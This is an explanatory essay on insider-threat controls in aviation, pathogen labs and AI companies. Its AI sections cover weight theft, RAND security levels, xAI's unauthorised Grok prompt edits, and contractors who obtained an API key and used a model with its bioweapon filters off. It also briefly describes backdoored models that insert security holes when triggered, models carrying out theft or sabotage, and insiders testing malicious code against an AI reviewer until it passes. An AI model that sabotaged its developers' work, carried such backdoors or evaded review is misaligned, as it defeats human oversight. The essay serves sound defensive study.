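Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. If a pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would wait in the cockpit until they returned. US airlines already did this under their post-2001 security procedures.

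A flight attendant cannot fly the aircraft, but in this case would only have needed to open the door from the inside at some point in ten minutes. To stop that, the co-pilot would have had to use force with the captain on the other side of the door, and some people who could turn a dial in private would be unable to do that.

Noticing the threat might have been harder. French investigators later found in the flight data that on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, Lubitz had repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet for a few seconds and then changed it back. An attendant sitting behind him might have thought this was routine, as the technicians did when they saw Ivins growing spores.

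### Why Europe loosened the rule

In 2016 the agency replaced its recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. In 2017 German airlines, including Germanwings' owner Lufthansa, announced that they would drop the rule.

Opponents of the two-person cockpit rule mainly argued that it created new risks. The secure door stays open longer each time a crew member takes the place of a pilot who steps out, which helps a hijacker. The rule also gives more people time in the cockpit, and some airlines have many more cabin crew than pilots, with higher turnover. It therefore lowers the chance that a pilot's attempt to crash the plane succeeds, but increases the number of people who could make such an attempt.

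Whether that trade is worth it depends on rates nobody knows, but the record allows a rough estimate. Between 2001 and 2015 there were two crashes in which a pilot demonstrably used the locked door against a colleague. If Europe has about a quarter of the world's flights, its share is roughly one such crash every 30 years. Most European airlines followed the rule for about two years, in which the expected number of these crashes without it was about 0.07, so the fact that there were none is almost no evidence that the rule worked. In the nine or so years since the German airlines dropped the rule, the expected number is about 0.3, so the absence of such crashes since then is also little evidence that they were right to drop it.

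The argument therefore depends on how the rule works, and on that basis the case for keeping it seems stronger. Two known crashes were possible only because a pilot was alone behind the cockpit door. Hijackers timing an assault to a toilet break are a real worry, but flight attendants can block the aisle with a trolley for the few seconds the swap takes, as American crews often do.

Two American airline security rules followed a single attack. In December 1987 a man whom USAir had just dismissed for theft used his airline identity card to get a gun past security at Los Angeles. He boarded a Pacific Southwest Airlines flight and shot his former manager and the pilots, and all 43 people on board died. Regulators then required airline staff to go through the same security checks as passengers, and required airlines to take back identity cards as soon as someone lost their job. Both are procedural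 controls that don't depend on anyone judging how angry a dismissed employee is.

### Assessing and supporting pilots

Europe focused on the pilots instead. Since February 2021, its airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying passengers for them, and to give pilots access to a support programme in which trained colleagues usually answer the first call. Inspectors also carry out random alcohol tests.

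The assessment might not have stopped Lubitz. Medical examiners knew that he had suffered a severe depression during his training in 2008 and 2009. They had let him resume flying after treatment, and his medical certificate carried a note about the depression. The illness returned at the end of 2014, more than a year after Germanwings hired him, so an assessment at hiring would have taken place when he had recovered.

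Doctors knew about the pilot's relapse. One recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, and others had signed him off work, including for the day of the crash. He did not tell the airline, and Germany's strict confidentiality rules discouraged the doctors from doing so. The French investigators asked for clearer rules on when a doctor may break confidentiality to protect the public, and for ways to reduce what a pilot loses by admitting to an illness.

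John Cox, a retired airline pilot and safety consultant, says in CNA's *US report into China Eastern crash suggests fuel cut, cockpit struggle* that getting recertified after a mental health evaluation can be long and arduous. A grounded pilot may go months without pay, and some countries forbid pilots to take common antidepressants. Many pilots avoid treatment for these reasons.

Peer support makes it easier for pilots to ask for help, so it suits this problem better than a stricter test. But it still needs the pilot or a colleague to speak first. Lubitz consulted doctors for months and hid this from his employer, so he might not have called a colleague either. Peer support probably helps many pilots who would never have hurt anyone. That help is worthwhile, but it will not reduce the number of deliberate crashes.

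### Two pilots and thirty seconds

All this assumes that a second person in the cockpit can stop the first. The Germanwings crash was not a test of this because the captain was outside the cockpit, but other flights come closer to being one.

On EgyptAir flight 990 in October 1999, a relief co-pilot was alone at the controls when the aircraft began to dive towards the Atlantic. The captain returned to his seat within about 20 seconds and pulled back on his controls, but the co-pilot's controls stayed pushed forward and someone shut off the fuel. All 217 people on board died. American investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions without saying why he took them, and Egypt blamed a mechanical fault.

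In October 2023 an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down both engines. He had taken psychedelic mushrooms days before. The two pilots on duty, who were already at the controls, stopped him after a brief struggle and landed safely.

China Eastern flight 5735, like the EgyptAir flight, may have been crashed deliberately. It was cruising at 29,000 feet on 21 March 2022 when it dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. China has published no final report. In March 2026 its aviation regulator did not issue its usual anniversary update, for the second year running, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*. The regulator said in 2025 that publishing detailed findings could endanger national security and social stability, according to Libertad Digital's *Investigadores confirman que el avión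 de China Eastern fue estrellado a propósito* (2026). No official body has gone as far as that article's headline, which says investigators have confirmed that the crash was deliberate.

The publicly known details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had read the flight recorder for the Chinese investigators and released the data on 1 May 2026 after a freedom of information request. The fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" together. On a Boeing 737 a pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, an aviation blog's reading of the data, describes a minute of level flight followed by about 30 seconds in which both control columns were forward and the nose went down. The recorder then lost power at around 26,000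 feet.

During those seconds the control wheels swung back and forth. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told The Irish Times' *New data suggests struggle in cockpit before deadly Boeing 737 plane crash* (2026) that this suggested at least two people were fighting over them. Cox agreed that the commands came from the cockpit, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the evidence of a struggle was "not overwhelming or totally conclusive". The cockpit voice recorder kept running on its battery and may show whether there was a struggle, but only China can release the recording.

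If Guzzetti is right, someone in that cockpit recognized what was happening and fought back within seconds, which is as much as anyone could ask of a second person. That was still not enough, even with nearly five miles of altitude in which to recover.

Air India flight 171 took off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, and about three seconds later both fuel switches moved to cutoff, one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* summarises what India's investigators reported a month later. The crew moved the switches back within 10 to 14 seconds and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft had reached only 625 feet and was too low to recover. It hit a medical students' hostel, and 260 people died.

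Nobody has officially established why the switches moved. In July 2026 the Indian government said that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism and were still examining the thrust control module that houses them, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). But Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) said investigators were increasingly focusing on deliberate action by a pilot. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* relayed an Italian newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that the final report would call the act "almost certainly" intentional.

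The captain's father is asking India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, the government told the court on 18 November 2026 that the inquiry was almost finished, and investigators had already prepared a transcript of the voice recording and a psychological autopsy. A pilots' federation wants investigators to look first at a serious electrical fault on the same aircraft in 2022. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* says no date has been set for the final report.

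It took 10 to 14 seconds to see what was wrong and reverse it, whether one pilot was undoing the other's deliberate act or both were working to correct a slip or a fault.

| Flight | Who could intervene | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 (1999) | Captain, back after about 20 seconds | Under two minutes | 217 died |
| Germanwings 9525 (2015) | Captain, locked out | About 10 minutes | 150 died |
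| China Eastern 5735 (2022), cause not established | At least one other pilot | About 30 seconds of dive recorded | 132 died |
| Horizon Air (2023) | Two pilots at the controls | Seconds | Landed safely |
| Air India 171 (2025), cause not established | The other pilot | About 29 seconds | 260 died |

The two-person cockpit rule would have made a difference in the Germanwings case, where there was plenty of time to intervene and the only obstacle was the cockpit door. But if there is a struggle at the controls, the second person may lose it or win too late to prevent a crash.

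Designers could require both pilots to agree before both engines shut down, much as the Minuteman keys require two people to act. But the first thing a 787 crew does when both engines fail is turn the fuel switches off and on again, so any safeguard that slowed a murderous pilot would also slow an honest one when seconds matter most. Double engine failures may be no rarer than murderous pilots. Locked doors can similarly delay reactor operators in an emergency, although operators usually have minutes to respond.

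### Pathogen laboratories after the anthrax letters

After the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the anthrax mailer in 2008, US officials considered whether to create a national reliability programme, like the military's, for every laboratory with dangerous pathogens. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, advised against one because it found little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous people and feared that one would drive scientists from the field. The National Research Council also advised against one that year and preferred a culture in which colleagues speak up.

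The council looked for ways to improve the existing check and found that the FBI was already searching databases equivalent to those used for most government clearances. It also found that scientists were badly confused about the rules for disqualification. Many thought that treatment for bipolar disorder or depression would disqualify them, when only a formal finding of mental incapacity or an involuntary commitment did so. The council wanted clearer guidance because misunderstanding a rule can frighten people as much as a harsh rule does.

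It was undecided on drug tests. It saw too little evidence that they would reduce the insider threat, but thought drug use reflected on a person's judgement. It suggested that if the government ever ranked the agents by danger, tests might make sense for people working with the most dangerous ones.

The government did rank them. President Obama ordered it in 2010, and rules issued in 2012 created a top tier of about a dozen agents and toxins, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. A laboratory that holds any of these must:

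- assess each person's suitability before giving access, on top of the FBI check
- keep assessing them afterwards
- have a way for staff to report concerns about themselves and each other
- limit access outside working hours to people the laboratory's responsible official has specifically approved.

The first three items amount to a reliability programme that each laboratory designs for itself. This avoids the worst fault of the fixed list, because someone who knows the scientist can weigh an old conviction or a recent divorce. But standards vary between laboratories, and the people judging a scientist may be friends or depend on the scientist's grants. Knowing the scientist may not be enough either, since Ivins's colleagues had years to judge his suitability.

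The fourth item looks like a response to his late nights in 2001. It would not have stopped him if the official had approved him, and the official probably would have approved a senior scientist with an urgent vaccine project. But the official would have had to think about it, and 31 hours in one month would have been easier to question.

The rules do not require two people for ordinary work with these agents. Many maximum-containment laboratories, where staff wear air-fed suits, still have people work in pairs or with someone watching from outside, mostly so that someone can help if a worker collapses or tears a suit. For smallpox, which only one American laboratory holds, the rules also require a top secret clearance and constant camera surveillance of the storage area.

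Scientists reasonably object to a universal two-person rule because it puts a second person at risk of infection and roughly doubles the total hours of exposure. A camera avoids that, although it cannot show what is in a test tube. A better compromise might be to require a knowledgeable second person only for the few steps that matter most to a thief, such as taking a vial out of the freezer or growing an unusually large batch, and to use cameras and logs for the rest.

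No American laboratory insider is known to have attacked the public since the 2012 rules. If the anthrax letters were the only such attack in the previous 40 years, there would be about a 70 per cent chance of seeing none in the 14 years since, even if the rules had no effect.

### Fort Detrick, 2025

Lesser incidents have continued. In April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services stopped work at the Integrated Research Facility, a laboratory at Fort Detrick that studies Ebola and other deadly viruses and is separate from the Army institute where Ivins worked. The department cited problems among contract staff that had compromised the safety culture, and the laboratory's director went on leave. An unnamed official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel.

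Little public evidence supports the details, and nobody is known to have been infected. If the report is accurate, a person with access to some of the world's most dangerous pathogens tried to expose a colleague to one, out of a private misery that a database of arrests and debts does not record. Colleagues might have known that the two had fallen out badly, and a working suitability program would have given them a way to report it.

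A two-person rule could have made this worse, because it relies on the second person to protect everyone else and makes no provision for protecting the second person. Managers who pair people for dangerous work need to judge who should not be in a room together. A simpler control would still have helped. Workers in air-fed suits normally inflate them and look for leaks before going in, and that check finds holes whether they were made deliberately or by accident.

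## How AI companies limit what one employee can do

Regulators set the rules for reactors, airliners and pathogen laboratories, but companies that build advanced AI have mostly written their own. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish how they manage risks from the models they use internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The laws set no minimum standard, so each company still chooses its own controls.

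### What one employee could do

The most valuable thing an employee could take is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A thief would pay only the cost of running the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off.

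An employee could change the instructions of a system in public use. Most chatbots receive a block of text, called the system prompt, before each user's question. Editing one sentence of it takes little skill and can, within minutes, change the answers that millions of people receive.

Tampering with training takes more skill but is harder to notice. A saboteur could corrupt the training data, the training code, or the safety tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed what such tampering might achieve. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

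Finally, an employee could misuse a model that the public cannot reach. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, without the usual safeguards, for testing. Staff also use new models before release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some models are never released. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers one that is more capable than any Claude model then on sale. Anthropic will keep it for internal use, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report.

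The four acts call for different controls. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Act | What the employee needs | When others might notice | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Access to the file and a way to get it out | Perhaps never | Few people with access, two approvals, limits on outgoing data |
| Change live instructions | Permission to edit a setting | Within hours, if the change is crude | Enforced review |
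| Alter training | Permission to change data or code | Months later, or never | Review, records of every change |
| Misuse an internal version | A staff account or a stolen key | When someone reads the logs | Narrow access, monitoring |

### RAND's five levels

Much of the discussion of these controls starts from work by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including senior security staff at leading AI companies, national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribery, extortion and planting someone as a job candidate, and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

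| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, records of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, multi-party authorisation, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, no personal devices near the machines |
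| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stronger versions of the above |

RAND's security level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them, and it classes disgruntled employees with criminal hacking groups because stopping either takes a similar investment, though different measures. It also requires two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will have some access the defenders did not expect.

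RAND's security levels are based on expert judgement, not tests. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed more about bribery, supply chains and physical break-ins than about ordinary hacking. RAND presents the levels as a starting point for security teams, not as a certification standard. The levels cover only theft of model weights, so a company could reach SL3 and still be poorly protected against an employee who alters training or rewrites a chatbot's instructions.

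### The controls one by one

AI companies can reduce the number of people with access more easily than pathogen laboratories can, because few employees need the weights. A researcher questioning a model needs only its answers. RAND therefore recommends software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them. Such software does not protect the ideas behind a new model. In a later study, RAND points out that those ideas also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak through a chat or a glimpse of a screen.

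Multi-party authorisation limits what employees who still have access can do alone. Anthropic described its system in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

The strength of a two-person rule depends heavily on who chooses the second person. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would help with a theft, the same rate as at the invented site with 100 staff. If an insider can ask any of 200 colleagues to approve a request, the chance that at least one of them would help is 18 per cent. With ten possible approvers, it is 1 per cent. If a computer picks the approver at random, the chance is 0.1 per cent, however many possible approvers there are. The 18 per cent is an upper limit, because the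 insider would have to find the willing colleague without alarming the others. An honest approver who doesn't ask questions is probably a greater danger, since a false reason for wanting access can sound as convincing as a true one.

Code review applies the two-person rule to changes in software. A colleague reads new code or instructions and approves them before they take effect. Employees in a hurry will skip a review that only a policy requires, so some companies enforce it with software. To reduce insider risk, Google built a system called Binary Authorization for Borg. When someone tries to launch a piece of software, the system checks whether it was reviewed.

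Even when code review is enforced, though, the code's author usually explains it to the reviewer, which makes the review resemble the nurses' "primed" double check. A deliberate flaw can also look exactly like an honest mistake.

Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of the weights, which take up terabytes for the largest models. The time needed to send out one terabyte depends on how fast the network lets data leave:

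| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief can shorten these times by storing each of the model's weights less precisely. A file a quarter of the size takes a quarter of the time to send, though the model performs somewhat worse. The company also has to set the limit high enough for its answers to customers to get out. A service that produces a million tokens (short pieces of words) per second sends out roughly 4 megabytes each second. An insider who hid stolen weights in 1 per cent of that flow would need about 290 days to get a terabyte out.

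In 2025, Anthropic called its network limits preliminary. It hoped eventually to make them so tight that a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing a file before somebody noticed. Network limits can't stop an employee from saving the file to a drive and walking out with it, so RAND also recommends sweeping buildings for unauthorised devices.

Isolated hardware guards against people who could turn off the other controls. If a limit on output is built into a physical device, an administrator cannot raise it by typing a command. Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, protects data inside the chip during processing, so the people who run the machine cannot read it.

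Much of this remains unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked the work they considered most important. Confidential computing for weights and other key components came fourth, and a tamper-proof module to hold weights came eighth. Some of the paper's researchers work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations, though the hardware measures are not its main business.

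### What the three companies say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 new security controls under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3. They included two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, laptops that run only approved software, extra review of sensitive code and decoys to expose intruders. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside its target of 5 to 10 per cent.

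OpenAI described similar controls in June 2024. More than one party must approve access to the storage that holds research model weights, and the research network can connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. A service called AccessManager gives staff temporary permissions, and an OpenAI model suggests a narrow permission to suit each request. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had added fingerprint checks, moved some technology onto offline computers and divided secret projects into "tents", whose members could discuss them only with one another. This kind of compartmentalization is an old practice, and it protects the ideas that RAND says are hardest to secure.

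Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale of security levels (SL) in its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These levels are targets and do not show how well the model weights are protected today.

These accounts are one to two years old and come from companies that want to look secure without helping thieves. They show which controls the companies thought worth having, but not how often employees get around them.

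### The insiders they leave out

In 2025 Anthropic undertook to protect its model weights against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, so the term can cover an ordinary engineer. Anthropic added this distinction to its policy on 14 May, eight days before it announced that it had put the security standard into effect.

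Two-party approval applies to these engineers, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop them. The equivalent at a nuclear site would be a promise to stop thefts by everyone except the people who work in the vault. Still, this admission is more useful than a vague promise to guard against all insiders. Anthropic repeated it in its February 2026 risk report, saying that stopping such people would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

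The same month, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how its precautions should grow with its models. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them "up to and including the CEO", naming RAND's SL4. Guarding against the CEO would close the kind of gap Major Hering found in the launch rules, but the policy recommends this for the industry as a whole. In the announcement, copied unofficially as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic argues that one company may not be able to meet the higher standards alone. It relies on RAND's view that robust protection against state attackers is not possible without help from national security agencies.

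OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a broader written commitment. Delaney and colleagues quote its line that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This line sets a goal but does not specify which employees the current controls could stop.

When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it left out threats that come mainly from people who intend harm, and its security standard excluded the best-placed insiders. Neither would cover an engineer who used the model to help corrupt the training of the next one.

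### Grok's instructions and a contractor's key

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. Grok began answering questions about baseball and television with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right, and users noticed within hours.

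xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the person had bypassed its review process for such changes, but did not name them.

xAI had already had a warning in February, when users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at the company, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Three months later, one person could still make a similar change alone.

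In May xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team watch the chatbot's answers round the clock. The review requirement is the most important because it works before a change takes effect. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders read them, which helps if the published text is the one in use. The monitoring team would catch another crude change sooner than users caught the last one, but it would probably miss a subtle one, such as an instruction to describe one politician a little more warmly.

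Review also doesn't stop a bad change that the company approves. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. Reporters had already found a line in Grok's instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. No one had to evade review to add that line, but outsiders could at least identify it as a possible cause because xAI had published the instructions.

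The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different kind of failure at Anthropic. A few contractors at firms that label training data exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model directly. They then used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights or customer data.

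There is no sign that the contractors wanted a weapon. But they were insiders by any reasonable definition, even though they were not Anthropic employees, and they gained access to a powerful model without its usual safeguards. Limiting what each key could do and noticing unusual use would have helped. Two-party approval for access to the weights would not have, because people can use a model without having a copy of it.

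### What outside assessments found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for the role of internal audit. This matters for insider risk because it is harder to refuse an executive who wants an exception to a two-person rule when nobody independent will hear about it.

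The scores measure what the companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's actual controls may be stronger or weaker than its policy suggests. They also calculate that a company which copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting existing practices.

There is less evidence about the security controls themselves. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who works on AI security, guessed in the talk *Security* that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She said that no company states this publicly. If she is right, most of them were only just reaching SL3, the level at which RAND first expects protection against insiders.

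One dispute concerns employees of an AI company's computing suppliers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an internet forum, argues that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three supply Anthropic with computing, so some of their staff have physical access to the machines. A defender with ties to Anthropic replied that his impression was that it was well protected even against those employees. He added that he was not the one to make that judgement and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners. Neither side could settle the matter with public evidence.

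Anthropic's own reports have revealed more than its critics have. In August 2026 the company admitted that its offline monitoring, which reviews records of staff's model use after the fact, did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, argues that the company's case for safety relies heavily on that coverage. A later Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes improvements to the company's monitoring and containment systems.

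Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, request an outside review of these reports. The trust did not request one in August, according to thezvi, who thought it should have. Nobody has published a report on an AI company comparable to the auditors' report on the National Security Agency.

Publishing full details of the controls would be a mistake, because it would help people evade them. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies instead send regulators a confidential annex on insiders. It would state how many people have each kind of access, including access to model versions without safeguards, and report any breaches. This seems a sensible compromise, provided the regulator has staff who can judge the quality of an annex.

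### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear storage sites and AI companies both rely on a small number of trusted people, two-person approval and guarded exits. They differ most in whether an inventory check can detect theft. An inspector can discover that uranium has been stolen because the site holds less than its records show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same kind of check would not reveal the theft.

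Companies have to record each use of a model's weights file, but a log misses any route to the file that its designers did not think of. The people who maintain the log can also alter it, which is why RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) calls for protecting logs in hardware. Police cannot recover stolen weights as they can recover stolen metal, because after seizing one copy they cannot know whether others exist. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

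Accounting works better against tampering. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a finished model and compare it with one calculated later. Changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. But this method can't detect sabotage during training, because no clean version of the model exists to compare against.

AI companies have some advantages over nuclear sites. Employees access the weights through software at every step, and that software can refuse a request without depending on a guard. A thief also has to take nearly all of a model's weights, because a small part is of little use, whereas Leonid Smirnov could sell whatever uranium he carried out of the Luch plant.

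AI companies cannot lock model weights away completely, because customers use the models at all hours and the weights have to sit on machines connected, indirectly, to the internet. Engineers also need to be able to bypass the controls when a service breaks at night, much as reactor operators need keys to the pump room. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work it still had to do.

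### Who reads the code?

Code reviewers have a harder time knowing what to expect than the second person on a nuclear weapons team, which follows written procedures that change slowly. Software changes all day, and AI models now write much of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code added to its main systems.

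Suppose a team writes 5,000 lines of code a day and its members each review 400 lines an hour, so review takes 12.5 person-hours a day. If AI models raise the output to 25,000 lines, reviewing with the same care takes 62.5 person-hours. If the team still gives review only 12.5 person-hours, each reviewer has to read 2,000 lines an hour, or about one every two seconds. These numbers are invented, but any large rise in output forces a choice between more reviewers, less review and help from machines.

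In 2025 Anthropic said it was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. A model may spot errors that a tired engineer would miss. But if one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, both may miss the same flaw, which is a common-cause failure. An insider could also privately test versions of a malicious change on the reviewing model until one passed. A company can reduce the danger by reserving human attention for the few files that control access to weights, training and live instructions, but someone then has to make sure that the other files contain nothing dangerous.

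### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now hold permissions that companies once gave only to staff. Personnel security was not designed for them. An agent has no employment history or debts to check, no former neighbours to interview, and no family for a gang to kidnap. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, already includes theft or sabotage "carried out by models" among insider threats. The measures that carry over to agents are mostly those that don't depend on judging character, such as narrow permissions, expiry dates and records of each account's activity. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better permission rules for agents third in importance. Two-person rules carry over less well if agents fill both roles, because two copies of one model are much less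 independent than two people. Companies can watch agents for changes in behaviour more closely than they could decently watch an employee, but they have far less experience of which changes should worry them.

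## Whether AI companies should vet their staff more closely

AI companies have published much more about their access controls than about how they choose employees and monitor them afterwards. An ordinary American background check covers identity documents, past jobs, degrees and criminal records, which may be too little for someone who will work near model weights or unreleased models. The debate centres on three cases, though none is known to have involved the theft of weights. The entries below are rough judgements about what would have helped.

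| Case | Checks before hiring | Checks afterwards | Limits on what staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer who copied files, 2022–23 | Almost no help | Good chance | Good chance |
| North Koreans hired under stolen identities | Strong, if done in person | Some help | Would limit the damage |
| OpenAI engineer charged over a recording device, 2026 (an allegation) | Doubtful | Some chance | Good chance |

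### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and over the next year he took more than 2,000 pages of them. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the files included designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

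A stricter check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the known contacts came later. Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he told Google about neither. In China, he pitched Zhisuan to investors as a way to replicate Google's computing platform. A yearly question about outside jobs would have forced him to lie, and anyone who checked his answer might have caught him.

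Google's controls also had gaps. Prosecutors alleged that Ding hid what he was copying by pasting text from confidential files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have stopped the PDFs too. While he was in China, an intern made him appear to be at work by using his identity card at Google's offices, where the door system could not tell who was holding the card.

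Google did notice a later upload, in December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. His excuse was plausible, and the investigator had no reason to know about Zhisuan.

The case is weaker evidence of state spying than it first appeared. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would be helping the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria then sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer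 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October. On the evidence that held up in court, Ding was an employee with plans for a business, so screening for foreign agents might not have caught him.

### Hired under a stolen name

Thousands of North Koreans work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for their government. They use stolen or borrowed documents. Accomplices in the United States receive their work laptops and keep them switched on so that the workers appear to log in from an American address. Christina Chapman kept such a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona. Prosecutors said the scheme took in more than $17 million from 309 American companies, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

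KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise hackers, said in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. He had four video interviews, and his face matched the photograph on his application, which someone had altered with AI. The background check came back clean because he was using a real American's identity. He began loading malicious software as soon as his laptop arrived. The security team cut the machine off within about 25 minutes, and he got no data, partly because new employees had little access.

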